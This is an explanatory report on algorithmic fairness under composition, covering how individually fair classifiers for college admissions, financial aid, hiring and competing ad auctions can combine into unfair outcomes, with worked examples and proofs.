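# Fairness under composition: when individually fair AI components produce unfair systems

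## What it means for a component, and for a system, to be fair

Most definitions of algorithmic fairness concern a single decision-maker, such as a model that screens loan applications. In practice, several decisions usually determine what happens to a person. Research on fairness under composition examines whether a system is fair when each of its components is fair.

Suppose a website has room for one advertisement per visitor. An employer wants to advertise a technology job, and a shop wants to advertise household goods. Each bids fairly by the standard of its own task. The employer bids equally for equally qualified people, and the shop bids equally for equally likely buyers. When both bid for the same visitor, the shop pays more and wins. A qualified visitor who is also a likely buyer therefore seldom sees the job advertisement, while an equally qualified visitor with no interest in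 household goods sees it often. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) use a case like this as their running example in *Fairness Under Composition*, and prove that fair bidding can produce this outcome whatever rule decides which bid wins.

In this report, a component is one classifier, model or AI agent whose decision feeds into a larger system. Composition is how the decisions of several components combine to determine what happens to a person.

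In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) supplied one of the field's central definitions of fairness but applied it to one classifier at a time. They acknowledged that their work was "local" and quoted the economist H. Peyton Young, who had observed in 1995 that just decisions on a small scale do not automatically produce just outcomes on a large one. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) studied decisions made in stages, such as choosing whom to interview and then whom to hire. They asked whether a later stage can correct an earlier one, how much of the early fairness survives, and what each stage contributes to the final result. They found that combining fair stages does not always make a fair process. A year later, Dwork and Ilvento asked whether fair components make a fair system under composition in general.

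### Individual fairness

A classifier assigns people to outcomes, in the simplest case yes or no. The classifiers in this literature are usually randomized: a classifier gives each person u a probability p_u of a yes and then, in effect, draws lots. Individual fairness limits how far those probabilities may differ. For every two people u and v,

|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u,v).

D is the similarity metric, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how different the two people are for the task. A value of 0 means they are alike in every respect that matters for the task. At 1, the maximum difference, the inequality no longer constrains anything.

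Suppose two job applicants, Anna and Ben, have D(Anna, Ben) = 0.1. A classifier that gives Anna a 60% chance of an interview and Ben a 55% chance is fair to the pair, because the gap of 0.05 is within that distance. If Ben's chance were 40%, the gap would be 0.2 and the classifier would be unfair. Without randomness, a classifier that interviews Anna and rejects Ben produces a gap of 1, which only a distance of 1 could justify. An ordinary cut-off score therefore violates individual fairness for any two similar people who fall on opposite sides of it.

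Many different classifiers can satisfy the definition. Giving everyone the same probability always does, but such a classifier is rarely useful, so Dwork and colleagues look for the fair classifier that best serves the decision-maker's aims. Two decision-makers with different aims can therefore share a metric and choose quite different classifiers. In their example, one lender seeks out people with poor credit and another seeks out people with good credit, and both can be fair under the same measure of creditworthiness. This matters for composition because the advertising case consists of fair components with different aims.

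Whether a component is fair then depends on D, which is hard to obtain. Dwork and colleagues call access to a metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They imagined that a regulator would impose a metric or a civil rights organization would propose one, and that it would be public and open to revision. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, noted the difficulty of obtaining a metric when they proposed a definition that doesn't need one. Dwork and Ilvento describe this difficulty as the main practical barrier to adoption, but their theorems assume a complete metric for every task. That assumption makes their negative results stronger, because the failures they prove arise even when everybody agrees on who is similar to whom.

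Part of the difficulty is that there are too many pairs of people for a committee to rate. A pool of 1,000 applicants contains 499,500. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposed that a panel of experts rate a small sample of pairs instead. This gives a weaker guarantee, because no sample can ensure fairness for every pair. More recent work tries to learn the metric from people's answers. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) does so from comparisons among three people at a time. For *Elicited Adaptation* (2026), 10 annotators judged 500 pairs of criminal defendants from each of two communities, African-American and Caucasian, using profile cards that listed age, sex, charge and criminal history but not race.

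The other part is disagreement about what ought to count. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment on whether race belongs in the metric for scores that predict reoffending. Participants see pairs of defendants who are similar on a chosen set of features but have very different risk scores, and say whether the difference is fair. If a metric that includes race matches these judgments less well than one without it, race should be left out. Such studies can record what people think should count, but whether a court ought to adopt the majority's view is a separate and probably harder question.

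### Group fairness

Group definitions avoid the metric by requiring some average, such as the selection rate, to be equal across groups such as men and women. For the same pool of applicants, a selection can satisfy one of the main definitions and violate another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. An employer who selects 40 men and 40 women satisfies it. Hardt and colleagues, following Dwork and colleagues, raise two objections. First, demographic parity puts no condition on who is selected within each group, so the employer could carefully choose 40 qualified men and pick 40 women at random, of whom about 12 would be qualified. This can happen unintentionally, simply because the employer has little data on women. Second, an employer with perfect judgment, who selected exactly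 the 50 qualified men and the 30 qualified women, would violate demographic parity.

Their alternative, equal opportunity, requires that qualified members of each group be selected at the same rate. If the employer selects 40 of the 50 qualified men and 24 of the 30 qualified women, the rate is 80% for both groups and the requirement is met. The employer who chose women by lot fails it, having selected 80% of qualified men but only about 40% of qualified women. An employer who judged every applicant correctly would always meet it. Checking the requirement depends on knowing who was qualified, and employers seldom find out how the people they rejected would have done.

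Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, showed that these and several other definitions share one form, which they call conditional parity. It requires that among people with the same qualification, outcomes have the same distribution in every group. If no qualification is specified, this is demographic parity. If the qualification is being truly qualified for the job, it is equal opportunity. The qualification can also be something else, such as the department to which a student applies.

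Suppose a university has two departments, one that admits 60% of its applicants and one that admits 20%, and each admits men and women at the same rate. If 80 of 100 men apply to the easier department and 80 of 100 women to the harder one, the university admits 52 men and 28 women. It satisfies conditional parity by department but falls far short of demographic parity. Ritov and colleagues cite the real case behind such examples, graduate admissions at Berkeley for autumn 1973. The graduate division admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but an analysis by department found a small bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply to more competitive departments.

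In the Berkeley case, someone who examines the parts (each department) and someone who examines the whole (the university) can both calculate correctly and reach opposite conclusions. Equal rates for the university as a whole can also hide departments whose biases cancel out. But the finer comparison is not necessarily the right one. The decision-maker may discriminate on whatever goes into the qualification, and Ritov and colleagues warn that the requirement becomes empty if the qualification includes a stand-in for group membership, such as a postal code in a segregated city.

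Regulators use a simpler measure, the impact ratio. *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* defines it as a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In the selection that satisfied equal opportunity, the employer took 40% of the men and 24% of the women, so the impact ratio for women is 24/40, or 0.6.

The four-fifths rule sets a threshold for this ratio. Under the federal guidelines on employee selection, EEOC (2024), US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a disproportionate disadvantage to one group. The employer in the example would fall below the threshold despite treating qualified men and women alike, because the ratio doesn't account for qualifications. The threshold is a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant,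 and a larger one may not if the numbers are tiny. For example, an employer who hires two of five men and one of five women has a ratio of 0.5, but hiring one more woman would have raised it to 1. The four-fifths rule may not last in its present form. On October 16, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The guidelines continue to apply to private employers until such a final rule is published and takes effect.

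Individual fairness and the four-fifths rule can also disagree because the first uses differences and the second uses ratios. When a system's acceptance rates are very low, a small difference between them can still produce a ratio far from 1. For example, selection rates of 4% and 2% are only two percentage points apart, but give an impact ratio of 0.5.

### From the component to the system

A component is fair in isolation if it satisfies a stated definition of fairness when used alone. Dwork and colleagues showed that individual fairness survives any later step that uses only the classifier's output, and Ritov and colleagues showed the same for conditional parity. If a hiring platform fairly labels programmers as having high, medium or low skill, and an employer sends invitations based only on that label, the invitations are fair too. The guarantee does not extend to a second component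 that evaluates the person again, using other data or for another purpose, and most systems of interest contain such a component.

To judge such a system, one must first decide which result to judge. Dwork and Ilvento call the final result that matters to the person the salient outcome. For a student applying to college, it may be admission to at least one college rather than to a particular one. If admission is worth nothing to the student without enough financial aid, the salient outcome is admission with enough aid. For someone who needs two job offers to negotiate a salary, it is two offers.

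The choice of which outcome matters can change whether a system counts as fair. Suppose Mara and Jon are equally qualified, and two firms are hiring. The first gives Mara a 50% chance of an offer and Jon none, and the second does the opposite. Each firm is unfair in isolation. If the outcome that matters is getting any job offer, the system is fair to the two of them, since each has a 50% chance. But if the first firm pays twice as much, an offer from the second is no substitute, and the system is unfair. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends on a judgment about which jobs are interchangeable, which an audit of the two classifiers cannot provide. Dwork and Ilvento explicitly make this kind of assumption when they treat all colleges as equally desirable.

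The salient outcome also needs its own metric, which may differ from every component's metric. An admissions office may compare students by academic record and a financial aid office by need. Each office can do its own job fairly without deciding which students count as alike for the purpose of attending the university.

Components combine in several ways. A system may merge their decisions into one outcome, requiring either a single acceptance ("or") or all of them ("and"). Different tasks may compete for the same person, as the two advertisers did. In a pipeline, only those who pass one stage reach the next. An employer who must pick exactly five people selects a cohort, so each candidate's result depends on the other candidates. A recommender system may merge the scores of several models into one ranking. Many employers may rely on the same screening vendor, so an applicant whom the vendor's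 model misjudges faces the same error at each of them. Several language-model agents may confer before they decide, so one agent's answer can change the next one's.

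## Several decisions that add up to one outcome

Dwork and Ilvento use the term functional composition for systems that combine several decisions into one outcome using OR or AND. OR applies when a student needs a place at any one college, and AND applies when a student needs both admission and financial aid. Under either function, the outcome can be unfair even if each decision is fair.

### At least one yes

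Suppose a student has a chance p_i of getting into college i, and the colleges decide independently. The student ends up without a place only if every college rejects them, so the chance of at least one place is

1 − ∏(1 − p_i),

where ∏ stands for the product of the terms for all the colleges.

Dwork and Ilvento call a set of colleges OR-fair if these combined chances satisfy individual fairness under the metric that the colleges use. In their example, every student has a qualification between 0 and 1, and the distance between two students is the difference between their qualifications. One student has a qualification of 0.5 and another 0.01, and two colleges each admit a student with a probability equal to the student's qualification. Each college is fair because the gap between the two students' chances is 0.49, the same as the distance between them. But the chance of at least one place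 is 0.75 for the first student and about 0.02 for the second, so the gap grows to 0.73.

The second application raised the stronger student's chance by 25 percentage points and the weaker student's by about one. This advantage can't keep growing, because no chance exceeds 1. The table shows two students, one with a 0.5 chance at every college and the other with a 0.1 chance, when the permitted gap is 0.4.

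| Applications by each student | Stronger student's chance of a place | Weaker student's chance of a place | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.190 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.271 | 0.604 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.410 | 0.559 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.570 | 0.427 |
| 9 | 0.998 | 0.613 | 0.385 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.878 | 0.122 |

The gap exceeds its limit when applicants send two to eight applications, which is common. According to Common App's *End-of-season report, 2025–2026* (2026), first-year applicants on this US application platform averaged 7.06 applications each, up from 6.79 the year before. With seven applications, the gap in the example is 0.47. Real colleges differ in how selective they are, so actual gaps will vary. Dwork and Ilvento expect less of a problem where decisions repeat many times, as in advertising, as long as the system doesn't exclude the same person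 every time.

Equally qualified students can also end up with different chances if they apply to different numbers of colleges. Suppose two students each have a 0.5 chance of admission at every college. If one applies to one college and the other to two, their overall chances of admission are 0.5 and 0.75, although the distance between them is 0. Dwork and Ilvento mention that some students apply more widely because of differences in application fees, college counselling and free time. Extra applications can even outweigh better qualifications. A student with a 0.3 chance at each of four colleges has an overall chance of 0.76, which is higher than that of a student with a 0.5 chance who applies to only one.

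No college can prevent this by judging its own applicants more carefully. Whether it is unfair probably depends on why some students apply to fewer colleges than others. A student who applied to only one college has a complaint if they couldn't afford a second application fee, but not if they only wanted to attend that college.

### Why two fair colleges can fail together

The proof that fair colleges can break the limit needs only two identical colleges. Call the students u and v, and let u have the higher chance at each college. Both colleges reject u with probability (1 − p_u)² and v with probability (1 − p_v)². The gap between the students' chances of a place is the difference between these two squares:

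(1 − p_v)² − (1 − p_u)² = (p_u − p_v)(2 − p_u − p_v).

The first factor is the gap at a single college. The second factor is greater than 1 whenever p_u and p_v sum to less than 1. If the gap at one college is already the largest permitted for such a pair, adding an identical college pushes the combined gap over the limit. For the students with chances of 0.5 and 0.1, the second factor is 1.4, which raises the gap from 0.4 to 0.56.

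A college of this kind exists whenever the metric puts some pair at a distance D strictly between 0 and 1. It can give v no chance of admission and u a chance of D, so the gap after two applications is D(2 − D), which is larger than D. The college must also treat everyone else fairly, and Dwork and Ilvento show that this is always possible by adding people one at a time. Each new person starts with the same chance as the most similar person already included, and the procedure adjusts that chance only as far as any violated limit requires. Fixing one violation doesn't create another, because the distance between two people is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

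There is a limit to the damage. Take two colleges that may differ, and write p for chances at the first and p′ for chances at the second. Start with v's two chances and replace them with u's, one college at a time. The combined gap is then

(p_u − p_v)(1 − p′_v) + (p′_u − p′_v)(1 − p_u).

Each college's gap is multiplied by the chance that the other college rejects the student. Since that chance is at most 1, the combined gap can't exceed the sum of the separate gaps. The same limit holds for any number of colleges. The argument assumes that the colleges decide independently, and a similar assumption is unlikely to hold for employers when many of them use one screening vendor.

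By the same formula, two fair colleges make a fair system if both give everyone a chance of at least one half. Each gap then counts for at most half, so the combined gap is no more than the average of the two gaps and stays within D. Together the two colleges act as one fair component that gives everyone at least one half, so a third college of the same kind can join them and the system stays fair, and so on.

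Dwork and Ilvento state a more general version, in which a fair college that gives everyone at least a one-half chance joins a set of colleges that together also give everyone at least that chance. Their proof requires the existing set to be OR-fair as a whole, but the lemma as worded omits this requirement, and the claim is false without it. Suppose each of two colleges gives one student a chance of 0.3 and another 0.4, with a permitted gap of 0.1. Together they give the students chances of 0.51 and 0.64. Adding a third college with chances of 0.5 and 0.6 raises these to 0.755 and 0.856, a gap of 0.101, which is just over the limit.

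With the requirement restored, the lemma lets someone checking a large system treat a group of colleges as one component. In the table, a set of nine colleges qualifies because it gives both students a chance of admission above one half and its gap of 0.385 is within the limit. A set of seven also gives both students a chance above one half, but it doesn't qualify because its gap of 0.47 is over the limit. Lenders who approve most applicants can meet the condition more easily than selective colleges can.

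### Every yes

When every decision must be favorable, the overall chance is the product of the separate chances. Suppose two identical committees must both approve a loan, and two applicants have chances p_u and p_v at each. The gap between their overall chances is (p_u − p_v)(p_u + p_v), which is larger than the original gap whenever p_u and p_v sum to more than 1. Chances of 0.9 and 0.5 at each committee become 0.81 and 0.25 overall, so a gap of 0.4 grows to 0.56. Under an "or" rule, chances this high would shrink the gap instead. So if a classifier uses the whole permitted gap for some pair, using two copies of it will break the limit under one of the two rules, unless the pair's chances sum to exactly 1.

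Admission and financial aid are a harder case, because the two offices may use different metrics. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a university that admits ten students with the same academic qualifications. Two have family money or a private scholarship, five need a quarter of their tuition covered, and three need all of it covered. The aid office has limited funds, so it offers each of the ten a full package with the same probability p. Both offices have treated all ten alike, yet two students can attend with or without aid, and the other eight can attend only with probability p.

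If p is 0.4, the office expects to spend the equivalent of four full tuitions. The eight students together lack 4.25 tuitions. By offering each of them the amount they lack with probability 4/4.25, the office could raise their chance of attending from 40% to about 94% at the same expected cost. It would then offer nothing to the two students who can already pay. Someone who examined the aid office alone, and counted all ten students as alike, would call this unfair.

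Whether the original system is fair depends on which metric applies to the final result. Under an academic metric, the distance between any two of the ten is 0, so the system is unfair for any p below 1. Under a metric of financial need, a rich student and a poor one may be far apart, so a large gap in their chances of attending is allowed. But a metric measures only how different two people are, not which of them should be favoured, so one based on need also permits a system that favours the richer student. Dwork and Ilvento tentatively suggest that the final metric should be closer to academic qualification. They add that the right metric for buying a home may differ from both the metric for getting a loan and the metric for finding a willing seller.

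The combined metric could instead be the sum of the two offices' distances. The limit derived for "or" also holds for "and", so fair offices that decide independently would always satisfy this metric. But they would satisfy it only because the sum permits larger gaps, including gaps that come entirely from money.

A stricter final metric gives no such guarantee. Dwork and Ilvento prove that individually fair offices can produce an unfair result if, for some pair of people, the final metric permits a gap below 1 that is no larger than the gap either office's metric permits, and both offices may treat the two people differently. If one office's metric permits a larger gap than the final metric, that office can use its full gap while the other accepts both people. If all three metrics permit the same gap, both offices can use all of it. Mossé (2023), in *Multiplicative Metric Fairness Under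 Composition*, gives an example with a permitted gap of 0.5, in which two classifiers each give one person a chance of 1 and another a chance of 0.5. The overall chances are 1 and 0.25, a gap of 0.75. Hiring in stages also requires every decision to go well, but only the people who pass one stage reach the next.

Many students face both rules at once, because they need admission with enough aid from at least one college. Suppose two equally qualified students each have a 0.5 chance of admission at each college, but one also needs aid, which each college grants with probability 0.4. Their chances at a single college are 0.5 and 0.2. With two applications each, their overall chances are 0.75 and 0.36, so the gap rises from 0.3 to 0.39. With five applications, the gap is still almost 0.3.

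### Equal averages that come apart

Group definitions can also fail because an average hides how chances vary within a group. Dwork and Ilvento compare two groups of people in the same band of qualification. Everyone in the first group has a 0.75 chance of admission to each college. In the second group, half have a chance of 1 and half have a chance of 0.5. Both groups average 0.75, so each college satisfies conditional parity. If everyone applies to two colleges, the first group's average chance of getting into at least one is 0.9375. In the second group, half still have a chance of 1 and half now have 0.75, so the average is 0.875 and parity fails.

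Yet no two people's chances have moved further apart. The gap between the people who began with chances of 1 and 0.5 has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.25, and the people who began at 0.75 are now closer to both groups. If each college satisfied individual fairness, so do the two together. Dwork and Ilvento treat the violation of conditional parity as a technicality. Colleges could avoid it by giving everyone in the band the same chance, since parity would then hold for any number of applications. But they would have to ignore useful information about who is better qualified.

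This defence is convincing if members of the second group differ in qualification. The band is then too wide, so a comparison within narrower bands would remove the violation. The defence fails if they are equally qualified and the colleges judge them less consistently, perhaps because they have less data about that group. In that case, half the group was at a disadvantage from the start, and the equal averages concealed it until the second application, after which 12.5% of the second group had been rejected by both colleges, compared with 6.25% of the first. Anyone who finds such a violation should therefore check why chances vary within a group before dismissing it.

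Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025), in *OxEnsemble*, train several medical-image classifiers to each meet a fairness constraint, then combine them by majority vote. One of their measures is recall, the share of people with a disease whom a classifier correctly identifies. If every classifier has a recall above 50% for every group and the classifiers err independently, voting doesn't lower any group's recall, so if every classifier meets a minimum level, the combined system meets it too.

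Equal recall is harder to preserve, because voting may help one group more than another. For example, if three independent classifiers each have a recall of 70% for one group and 60% for another, the majority vote reaches about 78% and 65%. Both groups benefit, but the gap grows from 10 percentage points to nearly 14. Rystrøm and colleagues consider such a gap less worrying, because it arises when groups do better than the level already set for them. The student with a chance of 0.1 also gained from a second application, but college places are limited, unlike correct diagnoses, so that student may well take a place from someone else.

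Other systems let a model decide some cases and pass the rest to a human expert. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) shows that equal opportunity can fail here too. This happens because a decision-maker who is fair across all cases may not be fair across the ones they actually decide. Suppose half of the qualified men and half of the qualified women are easy cases, and the rest are hard. The model accepts all the qualified men and 60% of the qualified women in easy cases, and 60% of the men and all the women in hard ones. The expert accepts 60% of the men and all the women in easy cases, and all the men and 60% of the women in hard ones. If either decided every case, they would accept 80% of each group. But if the model decides the easy cases and the expert decides the hard ones, the system accepts every qualified man and only 60% of qualified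 women.

### Differential privacy and fairness by ratio

Differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics about a database without revealing much about anyone in it, is more predictable under composition. Under this standard, changing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε measures the loss of privacy. If several analysts publish results, the total loss is at most the sum of their separate losses, even if they don't coordinate and even if they choose their questions after seeing earlier answers. Ten releases with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 1, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.7.

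Dwork and Ilvento argue that fairness has no comparable running total. The gap between two people may rise and then fall as decisions accumulate, as it does in the table. A system may also have to satisfy several metrics at once, and an increase that is small for one task may be far too large for another.

For a single task, though, the sum of the separate gaps does set an upper limit on the combined gap, much like the limit for privacy. But someone protecting a database can choose a total loss and divide it among the releases, whereas colleges that act separately may each let two students' chances of admission differ by the full distance between them. Ten colleges could agree to allow only a tenth of that distance each, which would guarantee OR-fairness if they made their admissions decisions independently. But two students at a distance of 0.4 could then differ by only 0.04 in their chances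 at any one college, and a selective college is unlikely to accept that.

Differential privacy compares probabilities by ratio, while individual fairness in its usual form compares them by difference. Dwork and colleagues considered both measures when they proposed individual fairness, and observed that the ratio version includes differential privacy as a special case. Mossé works out how one part of that version, which limits the ratio between chances of acceptance, behaves under composition. It requires that for every two people

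p_u ≤ p_v · e^{d(u,v)},

where d is again a distance, but one that may exceed 1.

Under "and", the permitted distances add up, as privacy losses do. If each of two committees gives one applicant five times the chance of another, the ratio for approval by both is 25. Under "or", the largest separate distance is enough, however many colleges there are. Multiplying a student's chance at every college by five multiplies the chance of at least one place by at most five, because some of the extra acceptances go to a student who already has a place. For the students with chances of 0.5 and 0.1, the ratio falls from 5 to about 3.9 after two applications. Mossé also proves that neither result can be improved in general.

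Ratios also detect unfairness that differences miss when chances are small. In one of Mossé's examples, one student has no chance at any university and another has a very small chance at each. If that chance is 1%, a rule that permits differences of up to one percentage point allows this at every university. After 100 applications, the second student has a 63% chance of a place and the first still has none. The ratio definition rules this out at even one university, because no finite multiple of 0 equals 1%. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) also favors ratios for rare outcomes, and notes that guarantees about differences do not directly carry over to ratios.

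But the ratio version depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. The choice doesn't matter for differences, because the gap between two people's chances of a place always equals the gap between their chances of getting none. The two ratios can move in opposite directions, because a student has no place only if every college rejects them, which means rejections combine by "and". For the students with chances of 0.5 and 0.1, the ratio between their chances of a place falls from 5 after one application to 1.75 after eight. But the weaker student is 1.8 times as likely as the stronger one to have no place after one application, and about 110 times as likely after eight.

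## Fair tasks that compete for the same person

Colleges and aid offices contribute to a single result for each student, but two advertisers competing for the same space on a web page want different results, and only one can have the space. Dwork and Ilvento call this the single-slot composition problem. For each person, a system may choose at most one of several tasks, and it must treat people fairly under every task's own metric.

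In the simplest system, two advertisers each use a fair classifier to decide whether to bid on a visitor. If only one bids, that advertiser gets the space. If both bid, a tie-breaking rule picks the winner. Almost any rule is possible, such as the higher price, a coin flip, or the visitor's own preference, and the rule can differ from one visitor to the next.

Suppose Ruth and Dan are equally suited to a job, so the distance between them for that task is 0. The job advertiser bids on each of them with probability 0.8. A household goods shop bids on Ruth with probability 0.6 and on Dan with probability 0.1, because Ruth is much more likely to buy. The shop pays more, so it wins whenever both advertisers bid. Ruth sees the job advertisement only if the job advertiser bids and the shop doesn't, so the probability is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. For Dan it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The job advertiser treated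 them identically, and the shop had a legitimate reason to treat them differently, but Dan is more than twice as likely to see the job.

### Why no tie-breaking rule is safe

Dwork and Ilvento prove that fair bidding can fail under any tie-breaking rule. A short version of their proof starts with two people, u and v, whose distance is strictly between 0 and 1 for both tasks.

1. When both advertisers bid on v, at least one of them has some chance of winning. Call that one the shop, and write s for its chance of winning v.
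2. Let the other advertiser, the employer, favor u by the whole gap that the job metric permits, D_job, while still bidding on v with some chance p_v above 0.
3. Let the shop never bid on u, and bid on v with a chance equal to the whole gap that its own metric permits, D_shop.
4. The employer now reaches u every time it bids, but loses v to the shop with chance s × D_shop. The gap between their chances of seeing the job advertisement is D_job + p_v × s × D_shop, which is over the limit.

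For example, suppose the job metric permits a gap of 0.2 between u and v, the shop's metric permits a gap of 0.5, and the shop wins all ties. The employer bids on u with probability 0.8 and on v with probability 0.6. The shop never bids on u but independently bids on v half the time, which cuts v's chance of seeing the job ad to 0.3. The gap therefore grows from 0.2 to 0.5, more than the job metric permits. Both classifiers can also treat everyone else fairly, using the same method of adding people one at a time as in the college example.

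The published theorem requires slightly less. Each metric must put some pair strictly between 0 and 1, but it need not be the same pair. That isn't always enough. Suppose the shop always wins ties, and any two people who differ at all as buyers are at the maximum distance for the job. People who are alike as buyers lose the job advertisement to the shop equally often, so the difference in their chances of seeing it can only shrink. For any pair who differ as buyers, the job metric allows any difference in those chances. Real metrics are unlikely to follow this pattern, so the exception matters little in practice.

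The theorem shows only that some pairs of fair classifiers produce unfair results when they compete, and many pairs do not. If the shop had bid on Ruth and Dan with the same probability, both would have seen the job ad equally often. If the employer had won all ties, each would have seen it with probability 0.8. But this second remedy would make the shop's ads unfair instead, because of two equally likely buyers, the one better suited to the job would see fewer offers on household goods. A platform concerned only with job ads might accept this, but it can't give priority to jobs, housing and credit all at once.

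Dwork and Ilvento simulated 100 students who could be invited to a seminar or a free pizza lunch held at the same hour. They drew each student's suitability for the two events independently, and gave each event a fair classifier that favored the most suitable students, with up to 30 expected invitations to the seminar and 40 to the lunch. When students selected for both events were always invited to the lunch, about 20% of pairs exceeded the permitted gap in their chances of a seminar invitation, by 0.07 on average. When a coin flip decided which invitation these students got, 14% of pairs exceeded the limit for the seminar and about 21% for the lunch, though the average excess was only about 0.03. The worst rule for the lunch gave students selected for both events a higher chance of the lunch invitation if they were better suited to the lunch. About 42% of pairs then exceeded the limit for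 the lunch.

These violations can arise without bad intent, but an employer could also produce them deliberately. Dwork and Ilvento imagine an employer who wants to hire men for a technical role and knows that more women than men mention teamwork on their résumés. The employer advertises a second role in team management, with a single opening, and bids aggressively to reach people who suit it. Many women then see that advertisement instead of the technical one, even though each campaign could pass a fairness test for its own role.

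### Choosing the task before the person

Sometimes the conflict can be removed. Dwork and Ilvento describe a school that offers free breakfasts at the same hour as a class for a college entrance test, so hungry students miss the class. The school can hand out bagged breakfasts to take to class. A web page can sometimes fit a second advertisement, but its space is limited.

For cases where only one task can win, they propose an algorithm called RandomizeThenClassify:

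1. Fix a fair classifier for each task, and fix the probability of choosing each task. These probabilities must be the same for everybody.
2. When a person arrives, draw one task at random.
3. Run only that task's classifier. If the answer is yes, the person gets that outcome. If it is no, the person gets nothing.

With a fair coin, Ruth and Dan each have a chance of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of seeing the job. In general, if the system draws a task with probability x, its advertisement reaches u with chance x·p_u and v with chance x·p_v. The gap is x·|p_u − p_v|, which is at most |p_u − p_v|, so it is within the task's limit. The other tasks' classifiers don't appear in the formula, so this holds whatever those classifiers do and however many there are. The platform can run the procedure itself, and nobody has to retrain a classifier or share data with a competitor.

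The drawback is that some advertising space stays empty. The table counts the advertisements shown under each of four rules if Ruth and Dan each visit 1,000 times.

| Rule | Job ad reaches Ruth | Job ad reaches Dan | Household ad reaches Ruth | Household ad reaches Dan | Ads shown in 2,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop wins ties | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1,740 |
| Coin decides ties | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 1,740 |
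| Employer wins ties | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1,740 |
| RandomizeThenClassify, fair coin | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1,150 |

RandomizeThenClassify shows 590 fewer advertisements than the rule that the shop wins ties, a drop of about a third. The shop loses half of its showings and the employer loses 240 of 1,040. Ruth's chance of seeing the job rises from 0.32 to 0.40 and Dan's falls from 0.72 to 0.40, so the gap closes mostly because Dan sees the job less often.

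Offering the space to the other advertiser whenever the chosen one declines would bring the unfairness back. Ruth and Dan would each have a 0.4 chance of seeing the job from the first draw. Visits where the coin chose the shop and the shop declined would add 0.16 for Ruth and 0.36 for Dan. The totals are 0.56 and 0.76, the same as if a coin decided ties. The space has to stay empty because filling it would make a visitor's chance of seeing the job depend on how the shop rates the visitor.

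If the platform changes the odds so that it draws the job 90% of the time, Ruth and Dan each see it with a chance of 0.72. Dan is then no worse off than in the original auction, and the total recovers to 1,510, but the shop keeps only a tenth of its showings. The platform would also turn away its highest bidder most of the time, which is probably why Dwork and Ilvento expect practical adoption to require better mechanisms. An advertiser can also repair its own result alone if it knows how often it loses each visitor.

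### Auctions that limit the damage

Two later papers keep the auction but change how it allocates space. *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) applies different standards within and between categories of advertisements. Within a category such as jobs, similar people should see similar advertisements. Between categories, the paper draws on envy-freeness, the requirement that nobody would rather have another person's share. Ruth therefore has a complaint if she would prefer Dan's mix of jobs and household goods to her own, but not if she would rather see the household goods. This standard is weaker than Dwork and Ilvento's, under which her interest in shopping could never justify showing her fewer jobs. It also requires knowing what she would prefer, and her clicks may not be a good guide.

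Chawla and Jagadeesan (2022), in *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*, address how ordinary auctions can turn small differences in bids into large differences in what people see. Suppose an employer bids $1.00 on each of two people to show them a job advertisement, and a shop bids $0.99 on the first and $1.01 on the second. The highest bid wins, so the first person always sees the job and the second never does, although each advertiser values the two almost equally. Chawla and Jagadeesan require that whenever every advertiser's bids on two people are close in ratio, the two people's chances of seeing each advertisement are also close. The simplest such rule gives each advertiser a chance in proportion to its bid, which here shows the job to the first person 50.3% of the time and to the second 49.8%. Their own rules also guarantee at least a fixed fraction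 of the highest total value possible without the fairness requirement, however many advertisers take part.

This guarantee covers only people on whom all the advertisers bid similar amounts. If the shop bids $3.00 on Ruth and $0.50 on Dan, a proportional rule shows the job to Ruth 25% of the time and to Dan 67%. The auction no longer turns small differences between bids into large differences in who sees an ad, but large differences between bids in one task still affect who sees the ad in the other.

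### Equal for women, but not for mothers

Dwork and Ilvento show how an advertiser can go wrong by trying to correct such a spillover by group. Suppose an employer wants to reach 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, 40 of whom are mothers of young children. The employer has a 50% chance of bidding on each person. A shop bids on 90% of the mothers and on nobody else, and always wins. The employer then reaches 50 men and 32 women, with the women made up of 30 of the 60 without young children and only 2 of the 40 mothers.

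The employer notices that it is reaching fewer women and raises its chance of bidding on a woman to about 0.78. It now reaches 50 women, so conditional parity holds between qualified men and qualified women. But 47 of those 50 women have no young children. The advertisement reaches 78% of women without young children, 50% of men, including fathers, and 8% of mothers.

The correction has mostly increased the advertising to women who were already easy to reach. Before it, qualified men had the same chance of seeing the ad as qualified women without young children, and now they have a lower chance. The employer can't detect this from its data if they don't record parenthood, and the law may forbid it to collect that information. The shop, however, has a good reason to use it. Methods that check fairness for many overlapping subgroups don't help unless someone can identify the subgroup. Even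 if the employer knew which women had young children and bid on all of them, it would reach only a tenth of them at its current price.

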